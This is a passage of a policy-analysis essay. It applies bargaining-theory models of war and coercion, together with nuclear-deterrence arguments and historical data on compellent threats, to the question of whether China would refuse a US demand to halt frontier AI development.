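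If power rises steeply, with an extra 0.1 of the stock adding 0.2 to the chance of winning, the first slice is only about 0.005. Each later slice is about 5% larger than the last, until the rival has nothing left. Such a rival resists harder at the start but has more to lose in the end. So the more an analyst expects AI to add to military strength, the more they should expect a rival to refuse even quite small demands.

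In the simplest case, the leader succeeds partly because the rules of the game let it announce a new division that the rival can only undo by force. Fearon notes that when *p*(*x*) = *x*, neither state would ever start a war to escape the present division, so a different way of bargaining could produce a different result. Rules like these fit a seizure of territory better than a demand to halt AI work. If the leader demands the chips in a Chinese data centre and China refuses, the chips stay where they are and the leader has to decide how to respond.

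### A jump in power and a reason to fight

The slicing stops working if one concession changes the odds all at once. Fearon gives the example of a river between two capitals. While each state holds its own bank, an attacker would struggle to cross. Once one state holds both banks, it can advance quickly on the other capital. A state that gives up its bank may lose little land, but it loses most of its protection.

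Suppose the leader holds half the stock and would win a war with probability 0.6, and the smallest further gain would raise this probability to 0.9. The discount factor is still 0.9 and war would still cost the rival 1, while it would cost the leader 0.5. These numbers are invented. Costs and benefits are easier to compare in per-period terms, meaning the steady amount per period that would be worth the same. A one-off cost of 1 becomes 0.1 per period.

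The leader must first prefer war to keeping what it has. It does, because war is worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 to it and it holds only 0.5. Fearon calls such a state dissatisfied. If the leader were content with its half, the river would not cause a war, because the leader would never carry out a threat to fight for more.

If the rival fights now, it has a 0.4 chance of winning and loses 0.1 from the war, so fighting is worth 0.3. If it concedes, it keeps its half for one more period, which is worth 0.05. After that, its chance of winning a war would be only 0.1, and its losses from the war would cancel that out, so the leader can take everything. Conceding is therefore worth 0.05 in total, and the rival fights rather than give up anything.

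A deal that permanently gave the leader between 0.55 and 0.7 of the stock would be better for both sides than war. With a share of 0.6, for example, the leader would have more than the 0.55 it expects from war, and the rival would have 0.4 instead of 0.3. But the rival knows that once the leader has crossed the river, nothing would stop it from taking the rest.

A smaller jump would also lead the rival to fight. With the other numbers unchanged, the rival prefers to fight if conceding would raise the leader's chance of winning from 0.6 to anything above about 0.62.

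The rival would concede if war were costly enough. If the war would cost it 4 instead of 1, fighting would be worth 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Conceding would still be worth 0.05, because the rival keeps its half for one period and can then surrender it peacefully. The rival switches from fighting to conceding at a cost of 3.5, about a third of the value of holding the whole stock forever.

With these numbers, the leader would rather keep its half than fight if war would do it more than 1 unit of damage, and the rival could then ignore the threat. A war between the United States and China could easily do each of them far more damage than these limits, mainly because of nuclear weapons. Those weapons may also reduce how much a rival loses by falling behind in AI.

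### Which demands would cause a jump

Even when power changes smoothly, a demand can cause a jump if the leader insists on having everything at once. In the simplest case above, where *p*(*x*) = *x*, the rival gave up 0.01 in each of ten periods. If the leader demanded the whole 0.1 immediately, conceding would be worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.1 to the rival and fighting would still be worth 4, so it would fight. Fearon finds that if the disputed good comes only in lumps, the states are patient enough and one of them is dissatisfied, even a small lump can cause a war.

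Among the AI demands, a one-sided halt resembles the thin slices, while handing over every chip at once is a jump. If the rival delivered its chips in batches, the batch that ended its ability to train a frontier model would matter much more than the earlier ones. Inspections could cause a jump if one visit revealed something the leader could use immediately, such as the location of a hidden site.

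The line could also exist only in the minds of the rival's leaders. Fearon reports a suggestion by the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner that people may believe they have a chance with what they hold now and would certainly lose if they gave up any more, rather than thinking in smoothly changing probabilities. A government that feared a self-widening lead might think this way about a halt of even three months.

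In the model, whatever one state gives up, the other receives, so it fits AI imperfectly. If China stopped training AI models, the United States would gain only an advantage in later disputes, not China's progress. This makes little difference to the rival's calculation, which depends on what it loses now and how well it can bargain afterwards. The model also holds each state's other military efforts fixed. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux objects that states can bargain over power itself, which would let them adjust a concession until it no longer caused a jump in power.

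### What the different kinds of commitment problem have in common

A rival might refuse because conceding would weaken its future bargaining power, because the leader is pulling ahead anyway, or because it sees an advantage in striking first. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same condition makes bargaining fail in all three cases. War follows when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

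To write this down, let *M* be the amount that a state can guarantee itself by fighting, and let *B* be the value of everything in dispute for ever. When power is shifting towards the leader, bargaining fails if

δ × *M*(leader, next period) − *M*(leader, now) > *B* − [*M*(leader, now) + *M*(rival, now)]

In the river example, *B* is 10. The leader can guarantee itself 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 by fighting now, and the rival can guarantee itself 3, so avoiding a war would save 10 − 5.5 − 3 = 1.5. After the concession, the leader could guarantee itself 8.5 next period, which is worth 7.65 now. The shift is 7.65 − 5.5 = 2.15, which is more than 1.5, so no deal can prevent the war.

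Powell's condition is harder to meet than the break-even point of 0.62 because it allows the leader to give the rival everything in dispute for one period. Even then, a jump to more than about 0.83 would lead to war. For a jump to between 0.62 and 0.83, the outcome would depend on whether the leader was willing and able to compensate the rival. Compensation can therefore persuade the rival to accept some demands it would otherwise refuse, but it has to come before the shift in power because the rival will not trust a promise of later compensation.

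The size of the jump needed to cause a war also depends on how the model treats losses from war. In Fearon's version, war causes a fixed loss. If the states are very patient, this loss is trivial next to an endless future, so a jump of any size can cause a war. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, a jump of any size can still be enough. If the state under pressure makes them, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). For example, if war destroys 20%, the chance of winning must rise by at least 0.25, and if war destroys more than half, no jump is large enough. A rival that can make counter-offers is therefore less likely to fight than one that can only say yes or no.

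In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell questions how often such large shifts happen. A state that suffers a setback can usually recover some of its strength by moving money from civilian spending to arms. China could respond to a halt in frontier AI by building more missiles or drones, though these might not protect it from everything that better AI could do. The direct evidence is also thin. The strongest statistical support comes from American state politics, where a few legislative seats can shift power suddenly and parties that expected to lose power made their policies harder to undo. A study of 30 civil wars by Fearon and David Laitin found that changes in foreign support for one side often preceded the end of the fighting. Powell leaves open how important shifting power is as a cause of conflict.

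This is a reason to be careful when forecasting war. It is less of a problem when forecasting that a state will refuse, because a state can refuse without starting a war.

### Refusing when the threat is less than war

In Fearon's game the rival has to attack to reject a demand. A government that refuses to stop training AI models only has to keep training them, and the leader then has to carry out its threat, which might be tighter export controls, sanctions, a cyberattack or a strike on data centres. The rival will refuse if what it would lose by conceding, now and later, is greater than the penalty it expects for refusing.

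The following calculation takes the idea of a future loss from Fearon and Powell but is not in their papers, and its inputs are invented. As before, everything in dispute between the two states is worth 1 per period. The rival refuses if

*L* + *q* × δ × *D*/(1 − δ) > *E*

- *L* is the immediate loss from conceding, such as the profits of companies that have to stop work.
- *D* is the fall in the share that the rival can obtain in later disputes, in every period from the next one on.
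- *q* is how likely the rival thinks it is that the leader will use its new advantage.
- *E* is the expected penalty for refusing, meaning its size multiplied by the chance that the leader imposes it.

Suppose that by conceding the rival would lose 0.1 immediately and reduce its share in later disputes by 0.1, and that δ is 0.9. If the demand had no effect on later bargaining, an expected penalty above 0.1 would be enough to make the rival concede. The losses in later disputes add 0.9 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.9, so the penalty has to exceed 1.0, which is ten times as much.

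A promise not to exploit the concession lowers this figure only to the extent that the rival believes it. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the leader will keep its word, the future loss is halved and the penalty has to exceed 0.55. These results depend heavily on how much the rival cares about the future:

| Discount factor | Value of the future loss | Penalty needed without a promise | Penalty needed with a half-believed promise |
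|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.05 |

Nobody can measure a government's discount factor, and a small error makes a large difference when the factor is close to 1. An analyst should therefore try several values before deciding that a threat is large enough to make the government give in. If the forecast changes from acceptance to refusal as the factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the calculation can't show which the government will choose.

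The calculation assumes that the rival's position never recovers. If it could regain its old share after three periods, the future loss would be 0.24 and the penalty needed would be 0.34. So it matters whether a country could rebuild its chip stock in two years or would lose its place in AI for good. The penalty also has to last as long as the loss. Sanctions that reduce the rival's payoff by 0.05 in every period amount to a penalty of 0.5 if they last forever, but only about 0.14 if they last three periods.

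*D* is the difference between conceding and refusing, so an analyst should measure it from where the rival would end up if it refused, not from its position today. Suppose the leader is pulling ahead and the rival's share in later disputes would fall by 0.04 even if it refused. A concession that lowers its share by 0.1 then lowers it by only 0.06 more than refusing would, and the penalty needed falls to 0.64. A rival that expects to lose the race has less to protect by refusing, but it may also believe that it has little time left in which refusing would help.

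Some penalties would also take away the future bargaining power that the rival is trying to protect. If the leader could certainly destroy the rival's data centres, refusing would not preserve the rival's AI programme, and its future loss would be about the same whether it conceded or refused. It might therefore concede to avoid the additional damage. If an attack would destroy only some of the data centres, or if the rival could rebuild them in secret, refusing would still protect part of its future position. Export controls are a weaker version of this threat. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, so it can threaten China only with further restrictions.

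**Punishment despite compliance.** *E* should count only the extra penalty that the rival faces by refusing. Suppose the leader threatens a penalty of 2.0 and the rival sees a 60% chance that it will be imposed if the rival refuses. The expected penalty is 1.2, enough to make the rival concede in the main example. But if the rival also sees a 20% chance of the same penalty even if it concedes, the extra penalty for refusing is only 0.8, and it refuses. A government has little reason to halt its AI work if it expects to keep losing access to American technology afterward.

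The chance that the leader carries out its threat depends on how much doing so would hurt the leader. A threatened loss of 2.0 with a 40% chance of happening is an expected loss of only 0.8. Powell gives one reason a leader might go further than its rival expects. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A leader that believes it cannot sustain an endless AI race could similarly decide that punishing a refusal now would hurt it less than competing for decades.

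The rival's leaders might also care about keeping their jobs. Powell shows that a governing faction may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country if war gives it a better chance of staying in power. The same logic applies to refusing a demand. Suppose whoever governs gets 80% of the benefits and the opposing faction gets 20%. If the present leaders have a 90% chance of staying in power after refusing and a 70% chance after conceding, they can expect 74% of the benefits if they refuse and 62% if they concede. They will refuse unless conceding makes the country at least 19% better off. Leaders who want a reputation for resisting pressure have another reason to refuse.

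Dividing a demand into parts can still work when the threat is less than war. In the main example, the rival would lose 0.1 in total by conceding a tenth of what the leader wants, so a threatened penalty of 0.2 would be enough. If the leader could make the same threat ten times, it would get the whole concession, which a single threat of that size could not achieve. The rival can prevent this if it believes that refusing the first part would end the demands, because it should then weigh the penalty against the value of all ten parts. Holding out is harder if the rival expects the demands to continue even after it refuses.

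### When an analyst leaves out the future loss

An analyst who looks only at the immediate loss in the main example will conclude that a penalty of 0.1 is enough to make the rival concede. To be safe, the leader might threaten a penalty of 0.3, three times the immediate loss. The rival still refuses, because it would concede only if it expected a penalty above 1.0. The leader can then back down, which makes its next threat less believable, or carry out a punishment that hurts both sides and doesn't achieve a halt.

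The leader is also likely to misread the refusal. If the leader thinks complying would do the rival little harm, a government that refuses looks irrational or seems to be hiding something worse than the leader had suspected. Either way, the leader would see reason to threaten more. But the rival might be responding sensibly to a loss the leader has overlooked. Powell points out that better information does not always make a settlement easier. Britain became less willing to make concessions to Hitler in 1939 as it learned more about what he wanted. Clearer talks between Washington and Beijing could likewise confirm Chinese fears about how the United States would use a lead in AI.

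Leaving out the future loss also makes promises look useless, because a promise of restraint would change nothing for a rival worried only about its immediate losses. In the main example, a half-believed promise lowers the penalty needed by 0.45, more than the leader's initial threat of 0.3. An analyst who included the future loss would have advised the leader to work on the promise as well as the threat.

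Not every demand threatens the rival's future bargaining power. A request to share warnings about AI accidents would have little effect on later bargaining, so *D* would be close to zero. A refusal would need another explanation, such as distrust of the channel or anger over a separate dispute.

Raising the threat can backfire if it makes the leader's promise of restraint less believable. Suppose the leader threatens a penalty worth 0.6, and the rival sees a 50% chance that the leader will break its promise and exploit the concession. The rival concedes, because any penalty above 0.55 makes conceding the better choice. If the leader instead threatens 0.8, and the rival concludes from this aggressiveness that the chance of exploitation is 90%, the penalty needed rises to 0.91 and the rival refuses.

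## Estimating how large the loss looks to a nuclear-armed rival

The worked example assumed that conceding would cut the rival's share in later disputes by 0.1. For China, the real figure depends heavily on its nuclear weapons. If those weapons would protect it however far it fell behind in AI, China would lose fairly little in later disputes by halting development. If a large enough lead in AI would let the United States destroy or block them, China could lose almost everything the two countries are disputing.

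Most writing on this question is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policy circles took up the idea that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. James Fearon, whose bargaining models explain why a rival might refuse, doubts that the first state to build AGI would gain such a lead.

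### Why nuclear weapons might limit the loss

Fearon sets out his doubts in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on how its army and economy compared with its enemy's. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities without defeating its army first, so relative size matters much less. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. American superiority has not persuaded it to give them up.

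Fearon thinks AI could undo this only by enabling either a disarming strike, which destroys a state's nuclear weapons before it can use them, or a near-perfect defence against the weapons it launches.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Its chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. Fearon adds that the operation involves thousands of steps and that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also make the strike harder by adding decoys. A cyberattack might disable the systems that pass on launch orders, but probably only for a while, and the defender can disconnect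 those systems from outside networks and use printed codes.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how reliable a strike would have to be. An attacker breaks even if what it would win is worth

[cost of trying + (1 − π) × damage from retaliation] / π

where π is the probability that the strike succeeds. If trying costs 1 and retaliation would cost 100, the prize has to be worth about 12 when π is 0.9, but only about 2 when π is 0.99. The last few percentage points therefore matter a great deal, and they are the ones an attacker could not confirm without a test.

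Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Newer missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm tracking sensors. A state that could no longer rely on missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities or release underwater drones near the enemy's ports. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

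Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction won by the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the issue. If he is right, a state that comes second in AI can still resist demands that threaten its vital interests.

He accepts that a state could still suffer smaller losses, because the first to use AI well in battle might seize or hold territory that its opponent considers less than vital. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, or help the United States defeat the attack. A halt could therefore hurt China in a dispute over Taiwan without making China itself any easier to invade.

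### How a lead in AI might weaken nuclear protection

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, disagrees that nuclear deterrence is so robust. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. AI could reverse this cost advantage by automating most of the engineering and office work that makes military hardware expensive.

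Pimpale thinks this could cut the cost of developing and making such hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford several huge projects at once:

- Radar satellites could look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather.
- Underwater drones could follow the submarines once the satellites had found them.
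- Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the missiles that survived the first strike.

The lagging state could respond by building more silos and submarines, but each might cost more than the leader would spend to defeat it.

His evidence for a tenfold saving is weaker than his argument about what a leader could do with it. He uses the finances of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which devote roughly half to 70% of their spending to research and administration. Automating all of that work would reduce total costs to between a third and a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production, including materials and technicians' work. Even a tenfold cut would only make the $10 million interceptor cost as much as the $1 million missile. The $100,000 interceptor in his example would need a hundredfold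 cut.

Pimpale also assumes that the lagging state's costs stay the same. If China had halted for a year and was 19 months behind, it would still have capable models and could make many of the same savings later. The leader would have to build its satellites and interceptors before China caught up enough to counter them.

Speed might still favour the leader, because nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated science, an adversary might find new ways to defeat such a submarine faster than its owner could adapt it. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would only buy time for a state without a comparable AI base. But some countermeasures Fearon describes, such as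 decoys and printed codes, would take much less time than building a new class of submarine.

A rival could also protect its ability to retaliate in ways that make accidental war more likely. Horowitz (2026) judges that states are more likely to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed when they are less confident in their ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and notes that the Soviet Union built such a system. So even if China could always keep its deterrent, the higher risk of accidental war would be part of its loss from halting.

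Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed that a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent, even if its information was incomplete. He does not try to show that AI could disarm a nuclear state. During the Cold War, governments had years to work out doctrines and build channels of communication, whereas AI might change the balance within weeks or months. A preventive attack is only one alternative to complying, but a government that would consider war to avoid a loss must think the loss is very large, even if Fearon is right about the engineering.

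### What leaders believe about AI

As with a self-widening lead, the forecast depends more on what the rival's leaders believe than on the facts. Mueller writes that AGI's effect on stability depends less on how fast the technology advances than on what decision-makers expect from it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that the mere impression that an adversary can find a state's warheads and submarines could undermine deterrence.

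A rival's beliefs about AGI can also make the loss look smaller. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expect to copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. He advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, but he thinks the American government has little influence over expectations about AGI compared with the companies that benefit from raising them.

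An analyst therefore has to estimate what the Chinese leadership believes, and the public evidence is mixed. One of the clearest statements of alarm is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in January 2025 in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, teach at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the military's first large computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI will improve existing weapons and also speed up science as a whole, and that it will favour attackers so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence. They write that the weaker side in a very unequal conflict may have no chance to act, and urge readers to prepare for a surprise attack by an adversary with AGI.

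Rong and Hu do not claim, however, that AGI would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, and they warn that inexperience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an adversary. The translator of their article found no follow-up to it. Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 moved towards practical questions, such as how to buy and deploy existing AI systems.

Specialists disagree about whether China's civilian leadership sees AGI as central to its strategy. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, thinks it does. He cites Xi Jinping's April 2025 call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, but Xi was talking about AI in general. Much of Johnson's other evidence relies on a Chinese term that can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, and the translator of the PLA Daily article thinks general-purpose AI usually fits better.

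Most other specialists see less Chinese interest in a race to AGI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, found in High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that Chinese technology leaders talked openly about AGI, while policymakers did not seem focused on a race to it. He told a congressional committee in April 2026 that policymakers were more concerned with making models efficient, getting businesses to use them and putting AI into physical machines. The Wire China reported in 2025 that most influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concluded that AGI was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but was not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

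Lu (2026), a scholar at a Shanghai foreign policy institute, writes in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, and that China treats AGI as a foundation for the economy and public services rather than a finish line. He also expects AGI to affect the balance of power between states. A Chinese official could therefore doubt that there is a single race to win and still worry about falling behind.

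China's behaviour also provides some evidence of how large the loss looks to its government. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and company leaders told visitors to a Shanghai conference that the government had not pressed them to stop, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). A government that expected the best model to decide the balance of power would probably want to keep it secret. But this could change if Chinese models took the lead, because China gives up less by publishing them while American models are ahead.

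Together, this evidence suggests that in 2026 China's leaders probably did not expect an American lead in AI to be decisive, though they may have thought it possible. Outsiders know little about what these leaders say in private or hear from the armed forces, so an analyst cannot turn the evidence into a reliable probability. It makes more sense to try several probabilities and see whether the forecast changes.

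### Putting nuclear weapons into the calculation

Under the refusal rule, a rival weighs what it would lose by conceding against the penalty it expects for refusing. Nuclear weapons reduce both. The rival loses less by conceding because its weapons protect its most important interests even if it falls behind, and it expects a smaller penalty for refusing because the leader will hesitate to attack a state that can retaliate.

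The result depends on the kind of threat. As before, everything in dispute is worth 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9 and the rival loses 0.1 immediately if it concedes. Suppose conceding would also reduce its share in every later period by 0.1 without nuclear weapons, but by only 0.05 with them. Its total loss from conceding is then 1.0 without nuclear weapons and 0.55 with them.

Now compare two threats, again with invented numbers:

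- The leader threatens an attack that would cost the rival 2.0. The rival sees a 60% chance that the leader would attack if the rival had no nuclear weapons, and a 20% chance if it had them.
- The leader threatens permanent sanctions that would cost the rival 0.08 per period, or 0.8 in total. The rival is sure that the leader would impose them in either case.

| Rival | Loss from conceding | Expected penalty: attack | Expected penalty: sanctions |
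|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 1.0 | 1.2, so it concedes | 0.8, so it refuses |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55 | 0.4, so it refuses | 0.8, so it concedes |
| Nuclear weapons, with a 10% chance of losing their protection | 0.96 | 0.4, so it refuses | 0.8, so it refuses |

In the first two rows, nuclear weapons make the rival more likely to resist a threat of attack and less likely to resist sanctions. They sharply reduce the chance of an attack, but they don't stop the leader from cutting off trade. When threatened with attack, the rival does better by refusing as long as it puts the chance of an attack below 27.5%. An estimate that low is plausible for a large strike on Chinese data centres. It is less certain for a cyberattack or quiet sabotage, because Mueller expects some attacks to be too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response.

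The sanctions would have to last, however. If the rival expected the leader to lift them after three periods, it would expect to lose only about 0.22 from them, and it would refuse.

The last row includes the fear that AI could undo nuclear deterrence. Suppose the rival holds half of everything in dispute and believes that conceding creates a 10% chance that the leader will become able to disarm it and take the rest. Losing that half in every later period would be a loss of 4.5, so a 10% chance of this adds 0.45 to the expected future loss, more than the 0.41 from the other 90% of cases. This added loss makes the rival refuse a demand backed by sanctions that it would otherwise accept.

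In this example the forecast changes when the rival puts the chance of disaster at about 6%. This threshold hardly changes if the discount factor is 0.8 or 0.95 instead of 0.9, because the sanctions and the loss both last forever. The size of the sanctions matters much more. The threshold falls to about 1.2% if they cost 0.06 per period and rises to about 11% if they cost 0.1.

Experts disagree over a far wider range than this. If Fearon is right, the chance of disaster is close to zero and the rival's loss stays near 0.55. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the second state to reach AGI is left with almost nothing, which would put the loss at 4.6. An analyst has to judge whether Chinese leaders give the pessimistic view more than a few percent probability, but not which view is right. The case for taking that view seriously resembles Mueller's explanation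 that nuclear threats work even when people doubt anyone would carry them out, because leaders take a small chance of catastrophe seriously.

As with the rest of the future loss, only the extra risk from conceding counts. If China thought the United States had a 10% chance of becoming able to disarm it even if Chinese work continued, and a 15% chance if the work stopped, the extra risk would be 5 percentage points. That falls just short of the threshold, so China might still concede if it thought racing would hardly reduce the danger.

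The demand itself could change the belief that the forecast depends on. A Chinese government that put the chance of disaster at 3% would lose 0.67 by conceding, so it would give in to sanctions worth 0.8. But seeing that the United States was willing to risk a crisis to stop Chinese AI research, it might conclude that American officials expected AI to be decisive. If it then raised its estimate to 10%, the same sanctions would no longer be enough.

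## Checking the forecast against past demands

These examples use invented numbers, so they show that refusing can make sense but not how often governments refuse. The historical record offers some evidence on that. Political scientists have counted how often threats succeed, and a few have tested the reasoning behind refusal on students and ordinary citizens. Several times, one state has also told another to give up a weapon or the means of making it, which is the closest precedent for a demand to give up chips.

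### How often threats have worked

The broadest record is Sechser's list of 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. He counts a threat as a success only if the target complied with the main substance of the demand. When the United States told Iraq to leave Kuwait in 1990, Iraq refused and an American-led coalition drove it out, so the threat counts as a failure even though the war succeeded. By this standard, 87 of the threats (41.4%) worked. Pauly and Weiss give 35%, and on either figure most threats fall short of full compliance.

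Strong challengers did worse than weak ones:

| Challenger's position | Successful threats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its armed forces than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not spend more | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Moved troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
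| Made no show of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

These simple comparisons don't account for other differences between the cases, and Sechser notes that a study by Beardsley and Asal found an advantage for states with nuclear superiority. Strong states may fail more often because they ask for more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a state that must choose how much to demand without knowing how determined its target is. In the model, greater military power encourages the state to make larger demands, which targets are more likely to refuse.

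None of the rows closely fits an American demand on China. Both countries have nuclear weapons, while the 45.8% group includes many pairs in which neither side had them. Only 20 of the 242 pairings of challenger and target are between major powers. The best known is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles after President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union gave up something it had only just acquired, and received promises that directly affected its security.

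China has been the target of 24 threats, more than any other state on the list, mostly because of Japan's demands in the 1930s. The Chinese government made concessions several times, and Japan launched a full-scale invasion in 1937.

*On Death Ground* (Haun 2010) covers only crises between a great power and a state too weak to threaten its survival. In 77 of them the great power demanded a change in the weaker state's behaviour, and it got its way without a major war in 43 (56%). If we also exclude the cases in which it used more than a token amount of force, the rate falls to 43%, close to Sechser's. Some of these codings are a matter of judgement. Haun compared 20 cases that his list shared with an earlier version of Sechser's, and the two agreed on the outcome in 16. Sechser counts the Soviet demands on Czechoslovakia in 1968 as a success, for example, while Haun counts them as a failure.

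A success in these lists means only that the target complied. Haun's successes include the Munich demand of 1938 and the American demand in 2002 that Iraq give up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq let the inspectors back in, and the United States invaded anyway. Success rates used to predict acceptance therefore include some targets that complied and suffered for it, and later targets know about those cases.

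### Protecting a reputation or protecting strength

A concession can weaken a state in later disputes without reducing its strength. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a state that gives in to a threat gets a reputation for giving in, which encourages further threats. A strong challenger could make up for this by asking for less or by offering something in return. But Sechser thinks military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate the damage to the target's reputation, so they offer too little and the target refuses.

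Both the reputation argument and the power-shift argument predict a loss in every later dispute, the quantity *D* in the refusal rule. In the reputation argument, the loss comes from others learning how little hardship the state will endure to resist a demand. In the power-shift argument, it comes from the state being able to do less than before, whatever others think of its determination.

Finland's refusal in 1939 fits both explanations. Fearon uses it to illustrate a concession that would have changed the military balance, and Sechser uses it to illustrate reputation. Stalin wanted a naval base at Hanko and a new border near Leningrad as well as the islands Fearon mentions, and at one point his negotiators went over a map asking whether the Finns would give up one island or another. The Finns would not have wanted Moscow to learn how much they would give up. But the land also mattered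 for their defence, so we cannot tell from the refusal alone which worry was greater. Perhaps 127,000 Soviets died in the war that followed, and Finland lost more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

Four kinds of evidence could separate the two arguments:

- A state protecting its reputation should resist even when the thing demanded has little military value. A state protecting its strength should give up money much more readily than fortifications.
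- If the concession is secret, other potential challengers learn nothing from it, but the state loses just as much strength.
- A state that can reverse a concession can recover its strength, but it cannot make others forget that it gave in.
- Reputation only matters if challengers are unsure how much the target will endure. A shift in power can cause a refusal even when both sides know everything about each other.

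The largest statistical test does not show whether states refuse demands to protect a reputation for toughness or to keep the strength to resist later demands. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) finds, across more than 200 threats, that targets give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges. Either motive could explain this, because a state that expects no further challenges has little use for a tough reputation or the strength to resist.

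Resisting to protect a reputation can also be self-defeating. Treisman (2004) points out that a fight may show determination but uses up resources needed to resist the next challenger, so even a determined state may sensibly give in. This objection applies less to a rival that refuses to halt AI work, because it can refuse without fighting.

Some refusals may have little to do with later bargaining. *Coercion and Provocation* examines cases where threats seem to have made the target more determined, and suggests that honour, as well as reputation, may be the reason. An analyst who saw only the refusal could easily mistake anger for a calculation about future bargaining.

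### Testing the arguments

Haun's dissertation tests two explanations of why weak states refuse great powers' demands. The first is that a state resists, if it has the means, when conceding would threaten its survival, for instance because it would lose homeland territory or control of its population. The second is that a state resists when the great power cannot credibly promise to stop at the present demand. Haun assumes this promise is hardest to believe when the great power has already deployed enough troops to back up further demands.

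The survival explanation correctly predicts 51 of the 77 outcomes, or 66%, and the commitment explanation 29 of the 67 to which it applies, or 43%. Always predicting that the weaker state would give in would have been right 56% of the time. The survival explanation's score also depends on nine cases in which the target had no means to resist, so Haun predicts that the demand would succeed even though the target might have wanted to refuse. Without that adjustment, its accuracy falls to 55%. Both explanations predict Finland's response correctly, but they wrongly predict that Czechoslovakia would refuse in 1938.

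In Haun's statistical models, great powers with more troops in place were more likely to get what they wanted, the opposite of what the commitment explanation predicts. This is weaker evidence against the power-shift argument than it looks, because troops make threats more believable as well as making promises less believable, and the first effect may be larger. Haun also measures what the great power could do next, whereas the power-shift argument depends on how much the concession itself weakens the target. Haun's measure would therefore be the same for a demand for an apology and a demand for a fortress if the same army stood at the border.

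In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested one of Fearon's models in a laboratory, where the experimenter can control the conditions. The 72 students, 36 in each of two versions of a game, were paired anonymously at computers. One player proposed how to divide a prize worth a dollar, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. Rejecting it cost each player 20 cents and set off a lottery, and the winner got the whole prize in every remaining round. The responder had a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30% from the second round on. After each round, the pair continued with a probability of 0.7 in the long version and 0.3 in the short one. This probability serves as the discount factor.

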